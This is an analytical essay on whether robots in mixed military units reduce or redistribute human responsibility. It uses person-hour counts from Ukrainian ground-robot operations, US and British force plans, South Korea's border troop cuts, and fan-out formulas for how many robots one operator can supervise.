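# Human-robot teams in military units: do they reduce human responsibility or redistribute it?

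## Mixed units, force multiplication and the kinds of responsibility

A mixed unit is a military unit whose planned strength includes both soldiers and robots. Armies have long used robots. Germany sent tracked Goliath vehicles packed with explosives into battle in the Second World War, and US forces had more than 8,000 robots in Iraq in 2006, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Integrating Humans and Machines*, an essay by the Australian general Mick Ryan. Armies now propose to give robots some of the unit's own work, such as carrying its ammunition, scouting a building or firing a machine gun. A soldier who does that work also has duties. A machine gunner must know where friendly troops are, stop firing when an enemy surrenders, and explain himself if he kills the wrong person. A robot can take over the firing, but nobody can discipline it or put it on trial. This raises the question of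 who answers for the soldier's work when a robot does it instead.

### Teams, autonomy and the loop

In human-robot teaming, soldiers and robots work on one task under one commander, with the robots operated remotely or acting partly on their own. Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, use the wider term "human-machine teaming", which also covers software that helps a headquarters make decisions. The US Army prefers "human-machine integration", which an article in its Protection Professional Bulletin defines as joining humans and machines "into one cohesive system or unit". Neither term specifies who directs whom. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, an essay on the ethics of such teams, argues that machines will increasingly direct soldiers in combat.

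An infantry company at Fort Moore, Georgia, has run a human-robot team since September 2023. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes a platoon of 18 infantry soldiers with drones, four-legged scouting robots and an armed uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) called ORIGIN. Each ORIGIN needs two soldiers, an operator and a gunner. The platoon leader is responsible for where every machine goes.

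A machine can be more autonomous in some functions than in others. A soldier steers the platoon's robot dog remotely. The platoon's reconnaissance drone can be steered too, or it can fly a route that its operator has marked with waypoints. Some vehicles find their own way, with mixed results. Watling (2024), in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, recalls trials in Britain and the United States where autonomous vehicles drove into ground too soft to hold them. A vehicle that picks its own path may still need a gunner for every shot, so an investigator learns very little from hearing it called "autonomous". Most ground robots in combat in 2026, including the Ukrainian ones, are remotely operated.

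With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval. The clearest example is the ORIGIN's machine gun, which has its own gunner. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. Watling, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, thinks this second arrangement is right for a small tracked vehicle that gives an infantry squad covering fire. He has watched such systems, when unsupervised, keep shooting at targets they had already killed and get stuck at a farm gate.

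Taking the person off the vehicle has drawbacks even when that person keeps control. Scharre, in *Ground Robotics*, a briefing on uncrewed vehicles, says the main gain is the freedom to take more risk. But the vehicle no longer has a human brain on the spot, and it depends on either a radio link or its own automation. When the link fails, the operator is no longer in the loop.

### What a force multiplier multiplies

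A force multiplier is anything that lets a force achieve what would otherwise take a larger one. The multiplier is the number of people the task would need without the aid divided by the number it needs with it.

As an invented example, suppose that a platoon of 36 soldiers with robots can hold ground that would otherwise take 54 soldiers. The multiplier is 54 ÷ 36, or 1.5. An army can use that gain in three ways. It can cut the platoon to 24 (36 ÷ 1.5) and hold only the ground that 36 held without robots. It can keep all 36 on that same ground and put robots in the 12 most dangerous positions, so that fewer soldiers are exposed. Or it can keep all 36 in their positions and hold half as much ground again. Generals and ministers often claim a smaller, safer and stronger force as if these were one benefit, but a multiplier of 1.5 is enough to achieve only one of them in full. Achieving all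 three at once takes a much larger multiplier.

The answer also depends on which people are counted. If the platoon's robots need 18 more people elsewhere to repair, tow and program them, then 54 people are doing the work of 54 and the multiplier is 1, though the soldiers at the front may still be safer. Watling objects to the first claim on similar grounds, arguing that technology tends to move people to other parts of the battlefield. He writes that, for land forces, the argument that robots make up for falling troop numbers is "entirely without evidence". He does grant that a squad with robots might be much more lethal than one without.

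The word "mass" also causes confusion because people use it in different senses. A RUSI paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2023) lists increasing mass among the reasons for building ground robots, and the British Army promises a "generational change" in the ability to generate mass on its *Human Machine Teaming* page. But General Sir Nick Carter, a former head of the British armed forces, told a House of Lords committee in 2024 that by mass he meant the number of human beings, as distinct from capability, a definition that excludes robots.

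The claims that robots reduce the number of soldiers, reduce soldiers' exposure and increase a unit's effect each need different evidence. The first needs a headcount of the whole army, including mechanics, the second a record of who is within reach of enemy fire, and the third a comparison between units with and without robots. Young and Winstead report that their platoon's air section destroyed whole enemy platoons in exercises before any soldier fired, and that its ground robots drew fire away from soldiers. This supports the claims about exposure and effect, but Young and Winstead were close to the experiment and give no results for a matching unit without robots. They also say that much work remains on making the ground robots rugged and on powering and controlling them at a distance. RUSI's *Uncrewed Ground Systems* reports the same weakness more broadly, calling the gap between the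 ideal uses of such vehicles and their present capability "significant".

### Cone, Ryan and Carter

On 15 January 2014, General Robert Cone, who ran the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, told an aviation symposium that the Army was considering whether it could shrink a brigade combat team from about 4,000 soldiers to 3,000 and replace the missing thousand with robots. Roll Call's *U.S. Military to Replace Soldiers with Robots?* (2014) carries the report, which came from the trade paper Defense News. *The Future of the Army* (Madrigal, 2014) quotes Cone as saying he had "clear guidance to think about" the idea. The budget prompted it, and *Smarter robots likely in Army's future, planners say* (Vergun, 2014) reports that Cone wanted to know which functions a brigade could automate to keep its capability with fewer soldiers. For 3,000 soldiers to do the work of 4,000, the robots would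 have to raise output per soldier by a factor of 1.33, not counting anyone outside the brigade who looks after the robots.

Colonel Kevin Felix, an Army planner, told a media roundtable on 22 January that a recent seminar had included "a great discussion" about levels of responsibility for robots that make their own decisions. He said the ethics needed a national debate.

Nine years later, the exchange that Cone described had not happened. The Fort Moore platoon, with its 18 soldiers, was the Army's first of the kind, so robots cannot have been filling a thousand places in a brigade before it. The Army's claim has also changed, from needing fewer soldiers in total to exposing fewer of them to danger. Its leaders now say that machines "will not replace humans" and that robots should make first contact with the enemy. The Washington Times (2025) reported a plan to field the first regular mixed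 platoons for that purpose by 2027.

Ryan wrote from the perspective of a smaller army. In *Building a Future*, published in The Strategy Bridge in December 2017, he argued that robots and artificial intelligence could let countries with "small, elderly, or declining populations" generate far more military power than their numbers had allowed, though he called the scenario speculative. A month later he suggested that one person might control a fleet of air and ground machines, and that units could then shrink and release people for intelligence work, planning and command. This would reassign soldiers within an army as much as replace them. In his full study, *Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces* (Ryan, 2018), he forecast that ground forces would employ tens of thousands of robots by mid-century.

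In *How to Plan for the Coming Era of Human-Machine Teaming* (Defense One, 2018), Ryan warned that under his proposal, an infantry soldier responsible for several vehicles while also working in a human team would face a severe mental load in combat. He listed "establishing responsibility for the actions of robots" among the problems still to solve.

Ryan's own army launched a robotics strategy in 2018, and the Australian Army paper *From Tools to Teammates* takes that strategy as its starting point. The forecast of numbers looks too cautious. In April 2026, Ukraine's president ordered 50,000 UGVs for his forces, and if they arrive, one army will have reached "tens of thousands" a quarter of a century early. Ryan wrote in October 2026 that things had changed faster than he anticipated. The claim about small populations is still open, because the number of machines does not show how many people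 are needed to run them.

Carter's remark is the most quoted, although it is also the least firm. On 8 November 2020, while still chief of the defence staff, he told Sky News that Britain might have "an army of 120,000, of which 30,000 might be robots, who knows?" The Independent's *Thousands of 'robot soldiers' could be fighting in British army* included the words "who knows", but some other reports dropped them. The National Interest's *Could the British Army Soon Be Manned by Robot Soldiers?* noted that he set no target, and in Gizmodo's fuller quotation he added that effect might matter more than numbers. LBC's *Military chief* (2020) reported 30,000 robots alongside 90,000 soldiers, the remainder of the 120,000.

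It is hard to tell whether 90,000 soldiers would have been a cut, because Carter's figure may have included reservists. In 2024 he told the Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that the force he had helped design a decade earlier needed at least 82,000 regulars and 30,000 reservists (*The implications of the war in Ukraine for the UK's ground forces*, 2024). If his 90,000 were all regulars, the army would have had more regulars than that minimum. If they included reservists, it would have had 22,000 fewer soldiers than the combined minimum. Either way, robots would have filled one place in four, which matches Cone's proportion.

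The regular army's target had meanwhile fallen to 73,000, and Carter told the committee that its size was now "too low and below critical mass". He mentioned robots in that session as something soldiers should train with, not as a cure for the shortage. British leaders have since moved to the claim about effect. UK Defence Journal reported in 2024 that the new head of the Army, General Sir Roly Walker, meant to double its fighting power in three years and triple it by the end of the decade. Henrys's *Head of Army lays out ambitions* reports that by June 2026 he wanted UGVs to accompany every crewed vehicle that deploys. In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence's *New 'spy' drones to give Army greater powers on the battlefield* tied an order of about a thousand small drones to the goal of doubling fighting power. Fighting power is much harder to count than soldiers, so outsiders will have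 trouble checking whether the Army has doubled it.

### Five meanings of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least five things, and a robot may affect each differently. A hypothetical artillery error involving no robots shows how these meanings differ.

An observer reports an enemy mortar and gives its position correctly. In the command post, a soldier who has been awake for two days types the position into the computer and swaps two digits. The command post officer should compare the entry with the observer's message, but only glances at the screen. The gun crew fires as ordered, and the shells kill a family in a farmhouse. The battery commander knew how tired the soldier was and had a rested replacement, but never made the change.

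Role responsibility is the set of duties attached to a post. Checking the entry was the command post officer's job, whoever held the post that night. Causal responsibility is how much a person's actions determined the outcome. Most of it belongs to the tired soldier, whose mistake with two digits sent the shells to the farmhouse. The gun crew's firing was also necessary, but the crew had no say in where the shells went and no reason to doubt the order.

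A person is morally responsible for something if it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. The soldier had gone two days without sleep, which is a good deal of excuse. The battery commander is harder to excuse because the commander saw the danger and could have removed it with almost no effort. Some people would put more of the blame on the officer who skipped the check, and that view is defensible.

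Legal liability means being open to punishment or a claim for compensation. If the law lets the family's relatives claim at all, their claim will probably be against the state, which made no mistake that night in any ordinary sense. A military court might also try the command post officer for neglect of duty. The battery commander, perhaps the most blameworthy, may have broken no written rule. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to a body that can impose consequences. The regimental commander, who was asleep several miles away, will still have to appear before an inquiry that can end a career.

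If software enters the position instead of the tired soldier and makes the same error, it causes the deaths as surely as the soldier did. But it cannot deserve blame, pay compensation or explain itself to an inquiry, so these responsibilities must fall on another person or on nobody.

### When responsibility is reduced, moved or lost

We can tell whether a robot has reduced human responsibility or redistributed it by comparing the unit doing the same task before and after the robot arrives, and tracing what happens to each duty of the soldier it replaced.

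Responsibility has moved if another identifiable person now has the duty and the authority, information and time to carry it out. That person may be an operator, a commander, or an engineer who tested the software years earlier. Writing the duty into a job description is not enough. A supervisor who has no time to look at the target has role responsibility on paper, but it would be unfair to hold the supervisor morally responsible too. Lawyers and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the requirement that people control a weapon well enough to answer for its effects.

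Human-robot teams reduce responsibility only if they leave people with less to answer for. When a robot carries ammunition down a mined road, no officer has to decide which soldier to risk, and nobody else has to make that decision instead. Fewer wrongful deaths would also reduce responsibility. But if fewer people hold the same duties, responsibility moves to them and becomes more concentrated. For example, Watling thinks two people could feasibly oversee the shots of a whole platoon's worth of robots armed with antitank missiles. Those two would answer for what many soldiers used to do.

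Responsibility is lost when someone ought to answer for a harm but no one fairly can. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Mixed units have to be compared with real human units, which also lose some responsibility. If the battery commander had lacked a rested replacement, and the officer had checked carefully but still missed the swapped digits, the family would still have died and there might be nobody to blame.

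In the same case, one kind of responsibility can shift while another does not. With an ORIGIN, responsibility changes little because a gunner still fires the gun and the section leader controls the rate of fire, as the leader of a human machine-gun squad would. If a supervisor could only stop the same gun, the duty to choose targets well would pass partly to whoever set and tested its targeting. The state's liability would not change. The supervisor's share of the blame would depend on whether he or she could have seen the mistake and stopped the gun in time.

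## Counting the people a robot unit needs

An army has to count the people who drive a robot, repair it and plan its routes before it can trace where the replaced soldier's duties have gone.

Total person-hours measure labour. They are the number of people on a task multiplied by the hours each one works, wherever they are. Exposed person-hours count only the time people spend within reach of enemy fire, as a measure of danger. A robot can raise one figure while lowering the other.

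### A worked casualty evacuation

By 2025 Ukrainian troops could hardly use armoured vehicles to collect their wounded, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). The fair comparison for a robot is therefore a team on foot. A director of the robot maker RoverTech says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone* that one casualty may need a medic and two soldiers with a stretcher. If these three take six hours to get there and back, the evacuation requires 3 × 6 = 18 person-hours of exposure.

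War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, describes a robot mission near Pokrovsk in March 2026. A Bizon UGV drove about 12 kilometres each way over 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier. A drone hit it and its operators briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. If a crew of three worked throughout from a shelter that enemy fire could not reach, the mission took 3 × 12 = 36 person-hours, which doubles the labour but reduces the rescuers' exposure to zero.

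Neither total includes the wounded soldier. If each journey takes as long out as back, the casualty spends three hours under the drones when carried by bearers, and six hours when carried by the robot, with no medic alongside. An officer who sends the robot no longer has to risk three bearers, but must answer for the casualty's longer journey alone.

A full count also includes the people who support the crew. Suppose a robot unit runs ten missions a day and has four repairers, two instructors, a communications technician and an analyst who studies why robots were lost. If each works ten hours, they add 80 person-hours a day, or eight per mission, which brings the evacuation to 44 person-hours. Stretcher teams need instructors and planners too, so a strict comparison would also count their hours.

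Moving cargo can give the opposite result. RoverTech's director says that moving 500 kilograms of supplies can take up to ten soldiers, each carrying 40 to 50 kilograms. With the same assumed times, the robot reduces labour as well as danger.

| Task (invented times and crews) | Total person-hours | Exposed person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty: three bearers, 6 hours | 18 | 18 |
| Casualty: remote crew of three, 12 hours | 36 | 0 |
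| Casualty: the same crew plus support staff | 44 | 0 |
| 500 kg: ten carriers, 6 hours | 60 | 60 |
| 500 kg: remote crew of three plus support staff, 12 hours | 44 | 0 |

Ten carriers, however, is a manufacturer's upper figure. In an interview with the broadcaster 24 Канал (*Це наш амбітний план*), a Ukrainian robot-company commander with the call sign Frank said that a delivery usually took two or three people. Three people working for six hours is 18 person-hours, and the robot takes more labour than that. Whether a robot saves work therefore depends heavily on what it carries and how the unit moved the load before.

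The zeros in the last column depend on where the crew sits. Designers gave many early Ukrainian robots a control range of two to five kilometres, according to War on the Rocks, while supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the zone that drones can reach. A crew on a short radio link may be well inside that zone. Andrii Otchenash, a National Guard officer interviewed in 24 Канал's *У нас окопно-бліндажна війна*, says the soldier controlling a hidden machine-gun robot may be only 30 to 50 metres from it. Satellite links and aerial relays let crews move back, but someone still has to load the robot and send it off. If one person spends two hours within drone range doing that, the evacuation has two exposed person-hours, which is still far below 18.

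### Ukraine's figures and who claims them

War on the Rocks reports that Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 frontline missions by 20 August 2026. The Defence Ministry's monthly counts, given in 24 Канал's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК*, are consistent with the robots reaching that total in 2026 alone. The counts rise from 7,511 in January to 31,398 in October and add up to 171,253 for the ten months.

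The ministry takes these numbers from a points system. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* explains that units log each successful mission to earn points that buy equipment. The count therefore leaves out failed missions, though their crews worked just as hard, and units have an incentive to log everything they can. In April, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that lives "were saved more than 22,000 times" in three months because a robot had gone instead of a soldier, as Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko report in CNN's *'Robots don't bleed'*. His claim treats every mission as a death avoided, although most soldiers who made such trips came back.

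Most robot missions are transport. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a whole battalion of ground robots, about 95 percent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 percent are combat, according to War on the Rocks. The brigade's monthly robot deliveries grew from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later, and the brigade says robots now do all its battlefield evacuations. The tonnage does not show how many soldiers the brigade freed from carrying supplies. Scattered, dug-in troops need more batteries, jamming equipment and building materials than before, so some of those 300 tons are loads nobody used to carry.

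There is less evidence for the combat claims. In late 2025 the Third Army Corps, to which the brigade belongs, said that one robot with a machine gun had held a frontline position for 45 days with no soldier there. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, reports that the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, which works out to about 22 times. Neither he nor CNN says whether the robot drove back each time or someone went forward to it.

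Even so, a robot could save the most labour at a guard post. If the post would otherwise need two soldiers at all times, they would spend 2 × 24 × 45 = 2,160 person-hours exposed over 45 days. Keeping one operator on watch around the clock would take 1,080. Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* says that one operator can cover three or four sectors from a shelter when the robots are dug in and detect movement by themselves. With three posts per operator, each post takes 360 person-hours of watching, a sixth of the original labour, excluding servicing. Most of Ukraine's robot missions would not see this saving because they are supply runs, which need someone steering for most of the journey. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer is meant to reduce crews for aerial drones as well.

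The 3rd Assault Brigade also says that in July 2025 it took a Russian position and its defenders prisoner using only drones and ground robots. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the brigade's NC13 robot unit, calls this the first such capture, but CNN describes the claim as hard to corroborate. Ukrainska Pravda reports a case in which Russian soldiers surrendered under the threat that a robot full of explosives would blow up their position. People flew the drones and drove the robots in the July operation, and no published count shows whether it needed fewer people than an infantry assault would have.

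Operation Vivaldi, the Third Army Corps' offensive around Lyman in the east, is the largest test so far. The corps revealed it in September 2026. Heavy drones dropped explosive robots about ten kilometres behind Russian lines, and robots and drones went ahead of the infantry. RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) reports about 15,700 robot missions and 3,300 tons of cargo. That averages 210 kilograms a mission, roughly what five people could carry, though some missions carried no cargo. The corps claims 125 square kilometres. Mediafax's *Operațiunea Vivaldi. În premieră mondială, armata ucraineană a trimis roboți de luptă* says 50 of those were retaken from Russian occupation.

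The corps's mine-clearing figures come closest to a claim about labour. LB.ua's *Третій армійський корпус першим в світі застосував НРК-розміновувачі у наступі* (2026) reports the corps's statement that robots cleared 30 kilometres of routes in two nights, work that would have taken two companies of sappers a week, and that no sapper was killed or wounded. If that is right, the robots probably saved a great deal of labour, since two companies are a lot of people. But the corps compares only the time taken and does not say how many people ran the machines. It also says that robots account for about 60 percent of the anti-personnel mines removed in its area.

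In Ryan's reading of Vivaldi, robots join infantry, artillery and engineers rather than replace them. In an attack near Lyman reported in November, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots and no infantry at Russian positions, and Russian drones beat them back (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). The story reached the press through Russian sources, according to the headline of Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. If 28 infantry soldiers had made the failed attack, a commander would have had to explain the dead and wounded. Losing 28 robots requires much less explanation, which is one reason some critics fear that robots make force easier to use.

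Ukraine's best-known figure on lives saved is a 2024 estimate by the General Staff, based on a model, that systematic use of ground robots could cut personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30 percent. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* presents this reduction as already achieved. That is very unlikely to have been true when the estimate was made, because the government financed its first purchases of ground robots only in November 2024. The real reduction may be smaller or larger. Measuring it would require casualty records from similar units with and without robots, which Ukraine has good reasons to keep secret during a war.

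### The people behind the machines

"So far, we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk," Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion said in July 2025 in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers*. He added that every UGV needs a crew. In the same article, Jakub Janovsky, an analyst with the open-source group Oryx, thought Ukraine might eventually need fewer troops both at the front and in support.

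Later evidence mostly supports Yabchanka. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found later in 2025 that deploying these robots was labour-intensive because each mission typically needed a team to supervise and support it. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) says that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the total number of people an army needs, although the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. Neither source gives a crew size, so the crew of three in the evacuation example remains an assumption.

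The growth of new units and posts can be tracked. The number of Ukrainian units using ground robots rose from 117 in January 2026 to 230 in May. In June a commander in the Da Vinci Wolves, Andrei Kushniarou, told Euromaidan Press that most brigades still had no specialised robot unit. By November The Kyiv Independent reported robot companies or battalions in almost every brigade. The soldiers in these units had to come from the infantry, other drone units or new recruits.

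Job advertisements show what the people in a robot unit do. The Ukrainian Ground Forces' *Master Technician, UGV Repair* lists finding faults, checking electronics and mechanical parts, preparing machines for missions and keeping repair records. Their *Robotic Systems Operator* describes a post in a reconnaissance regiment whose holder also maintains the control station, monitors stocks and reports damage to the squad leader. These are role responsibilities in the strict sense, and many of them did not exist when two soldiers carried the ammunition. If a robot breaks down while carrying a wounded soldier, an inquiry could ask who last checked the motor.

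A liaison officer in the Azov Corps told Euromaidan Press that units also have to modify "basically every one" of their robots before using it, and they often fit their own cameras and satellite terminals. Soldiers estimate that Ukraine has around 200 different models. The 93rd Brigade limits itself to ten and builds its own universal control board to make them more alike. Parts are scarce, and experienced instructors are scarcer. Good practice goes out of date in about six months, so crews need to retrain often.

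The workload per mission may be rising. A robot commander in the Khartiia unit says in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026) that robots near Kupiansk used to last 12 to 15 missions but now last three or four because of drones and mines. His unit once needed four or five robots to complete 60 missions and now needs 15 to 20. If most workshop time goes into preparing replacements, repair work in the example above rises from four person-hours per mission to about 16, and the evacuation takes 56 person-hours instead of 44.

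Failed attempts can push the figure much higher. War on the Rocks describes a soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed, and the seventh covered 64 kilometres and brought him out alive. At 36 person-hours an attempt, the rescue would have taken up to 252 person-hours of crew time. On foot, six failed attempts could have killed 18 rescuers, and no commander would have ordered a seventh. The extra labour therefore made possible a rescue that would probably not have happened otherwise.

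A robot unit also needs people to plan its missions. Ukrainska Pravda quotes a Khartiia commander, call sign Matematyk, as saying that headquarters sometimes send armed robots into action without allowing for their technical limits, and that commanders need specialists to adjust the task. Kushniarou has seen supply operators use the same route for half a year, which makes it easy for Russian drones to wait along it. An operator in a shelter has a duty to vary the route but lacks the strong personal reason that a soldier on foot has, so somebody has to check that the operator does it.

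### Predator and Reaper patrols

The US Air Force faced the same problem earlier with aerial drones. In 2011 it said that keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, and the larger Reaper took slightly more. Only two of them, a pilot and a sensor operator, were at the controls at a time. The others included the crews for the next shifts, teams who launched and landed the aircraft near the war zone, mechanics, and analysts who watched the video.

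The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018 and kept the Reaper. It has since tested automatic take-off and landing over a satellite link, which lets a distant crew do part of the launch team's work. This mainly removes people from airfields near the fighting. It does little to reduce the analysts' work, which grows with every hour of video.

Only two of the 168 people counted for a Reaper, about 1 percent, were at the controls. A Ukrainian supply robot is far simpler and cannot need nearly as many people, but an army that counted only its robot operators could also undercount the people it needs, on a smaller scale. The others matter for responsibility too, because an analyst who mistakes a farmer's tool for a rifle can contribute as much to a wrongful killing as the pilot.

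### Replacing a third of the infantry

The Third Army Corps has set the most ambitious target for replacing soldiers with robots. Its commander, Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, wants to replace around a third of frontline troops by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, published in September. Zinkevych gave CNN the same goal in April. In June the corps' deputy commander, Maksym Zhorin, gave an earlier date, saying robots should replace 30 percent of people at the front by autumn, according to a headline in 24 Канал's *НРК*.

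The corps' progress is unclear. On 31 August Frank, who leads a company of strike robots in NC13, told 24 Канал that they were moving towards 30 percent "successfully", but he didn't give the current figure. Biletskyi told Reuters that infantry now performs just 10 percent of the tasks it did before drones became widespread. This doesn't show that the number of soldiers at the front has fallen by more than a third, because a soldier who spends all day hiding in a trench is still at the front but performs very few tasks.

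The target also leaves unclear whether the total number of people would fall. Suppose that a corps has 3,000 infantry soldiers in forward positions, another invented figure, and moves 1,000 of them into robot crews and workshops. It has replaced a third of its frontline troops but is the same size as before. Those 1,000 soldiers are much less exposed, and they now watch a screen or repair a track instead of watching a treeline. If the corps instead sent them home and held the same line, it would need fewer people, but no one in the corps claims to have done this. In 24 Канал's *НРК взяв у полон росіян*, Zinkevych says that people will remain the basis of the army whatever happens.

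The supply of robots also limits this ambition. In July 2026 Kirichenko quoted Yuliia Trybushna of NUMO Robotics, who estimated that replacing most frontline positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 robots a year. Ukraine planned for about 50,000 in 2026. Trybushna's company makes robots and would gain from a high estimate, but the short service lives of robots near Kupiansk suggest the number would be large.

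An army may also have to replace its robots with people again. Ukraine says that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that the losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The figure is doubtful because the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally since 2022 was only 3,213 on 23 November. But the effect is plausible, since an army that has disbanded its carrying parties and then runs out of robots has to send people who may no longer have the training.

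### South Korea's shrinking army

In South Korea, by contrast, the army shrank first. Active forces fell from 563,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to Militarnyi's *South Korea's Army Shrunk by More Than 100,000 Troops in Six Years*, and 17 divisions and other large units disbanded or merged. The population is falling, and the government now wants machines to do the missing soldiers' work.

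In April 2026 South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said he would cut the troops at guard posts along the border with North Korea from about 22,000 to 6,000 and rely more on AI surveillance. Critics feared a gap in the country's defences. Two days later he wrote on Facebook that 6,000 was a target for around 2040, with reviews at each stage (quoted in ABC Color, *Seúl aclara que la reducción de tropas en frontera intercoreana será "gradual"*, 2026). Stars and Stripes (2026) presents the plan as an answer to troop shortages.

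The cut would remove 16,000 people, or 73 percent, from the guard posts but keep them in the army. Yun (2026) reports in *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops* that they would move to rear bases and go forward in an emergency. Fewer soldiers would be within range of North Korean guns on an ordinary day, but the army's strength would still depend on how many young people there are to conscript.

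Other work moves to other people. The ministry wants around 50,000 technical non-commissioned officers to run advanced weapons, and it will hand more of the work of guarding rear bases to private companies, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026). Ahn also proposed giving coastal surveillance to the Coast Guard. If only soldiers were counted, moving work to private guards and coastguards would look like a cut in personnel. A count meant to show who answers for a missed intruder would have to include them, along with whoever sets the alarm threshold on the cameras.

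According to UA.News' *South Korea plans to create border guard brigades*, the army plans to start with specialised guard units in two divisions in October 2027, finish upgrading its surveillance equipment in 2028 and have an AI system for managing border operations by 2033. Asia Business Daily reports that the ministry still lacks the computing power, with about 1 percent of the graphics processors it needs and no centre to house more.

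Armies consider ground robots mainly for dangerous jobs. After a North Korean mine injured three soldiers in the Demilitarized Zone on 21 September 2026, the army chief, General Kim Kyu-ha, proposed sending robots and drones on such missions. Officials are still studying how to do this safely because a machine could stray across the military demarcation line, according to *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026). An officer who sent a robot would no longer risk soldiers being injured by a mine, but might have to answer for a border incident.

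### Trenches, cellars and jammed guns

Robots still cannot do much of the infantry's work. Otchenash says that a ground robot cannot properly clear a building, cellar, trench or dugout. It can drive in with an antitank mine and blow the place up, destroying itself and killing everyone inside, but it cannot search the rooms. The deputy commander of NC13, whose unit has an interest in promoting robots, told Reuters much the same about trenches and buildings. RAND points out that soldiers can climb, jump and wade through obstacles that stop a wheeled or tracked vehicle.

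Robots have more trouble holding ground than reaching it. Kirichenko writes that when small Russian groups slip into a town, soldiers have to clear them out and stay there. He also cites Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who accepts that robots already take people off the front line but says current technology cannot replace them at scale. The robot at the 45-day post did hold ground, but it was defending a prepared position, and Ukrainska Pravda reports that attacking with robots is far more complex. A jammed round can also leave a robot unable to fire until a person comes to clear it, although engineers have begun to fit remote reloading systems.

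Zinkevych expects infantry to become a small, specialised elite for work that robots cannot do. That work includes entering a dark cellar that may hold enemy soldiers, civilians and people trying to surrender. The soldier who enters has to tell them apart within seconds, and no driver, mechanic or analyst has yet taken over that duty.

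## Setting how many machines one person supervises

If each robot needs its own operator, an army with 300 cheap robots and 100 trained operators on shift can use only 100 robots at a time, leaving 200 as spares. If one operator could handle three robots, the army could use all 300 without training anyone else. The number of machines one person oversees at once is called the span of supervision. It matters more as machines get cheaper, because an army can buy robots much faster than it can train people to watch them.

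Richard Drake, a guest contributor, argues in RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* that human attention is now the limiting factor in drone warfare. Most of the cheap drones in Ukraine have one operator each, and elsewhere a single machine typically needs several. Training someone to operate a remotely piloted weapon takes three to four weeks, and each extra machine adds another video feed and more decisions. Drake wants operators to set objectives and limits, approve attacks and leave routine steering to software. Fewer people would then answer for more machines, so whoever decides how many each person supervises needs to know how many a person can attend to.

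### Fan-out and waiting time

Robotics researchers use "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to put it right. One robot therefore takes up IT out of every NT + IT minutes, and dividing the total by the operator's part of it gives the number of robots:

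machines per operator = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a supply robot can drive by itself for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. The formula gives 10/2 + 1 = 6 robots. The operator helps the first robot, spends 2 minutes on each of the other five, and gets back to the first just as its 10 minutes run out.

When someone steers a robot the whole way, its neglect time (NT) is close to zero and the formula gives one machine per operator. Most Ukrainian supply robots are steered this way. A dug-in machine-gun robot that detects movement by itself can operate much longer without attention, which fits the report that one operator can cover three or four sectors.

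Olsen and Goodrich expect the real number of robots one person can supervise to be lower than the formula gives. The operator has to remember what each robot is doing, so every robot added makes it slower to help the others. Robots can also get in each other's way or run out of useful work. An operator who does not trust a robot will check on it early, which shortens the time it spends alone. The formula's result can also be raised simply by making a robot drive more slowly, because it then takes longer to reach trouble and so has a longer neglect time, even though it is no more useful.

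Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use the same idea in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* to work out how much time a robot's autonomy and controls leave for running other robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which people sent simulated robots on a search, and adding robots beyond about eight brought much less benefit. That limit depends heavily on the task, and some tasks may have none.

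The original formula assumes that an operator notices every problem at once and that two robots never need help together. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct this by adding waiting time (WT) to interaction time:

machines per operator = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

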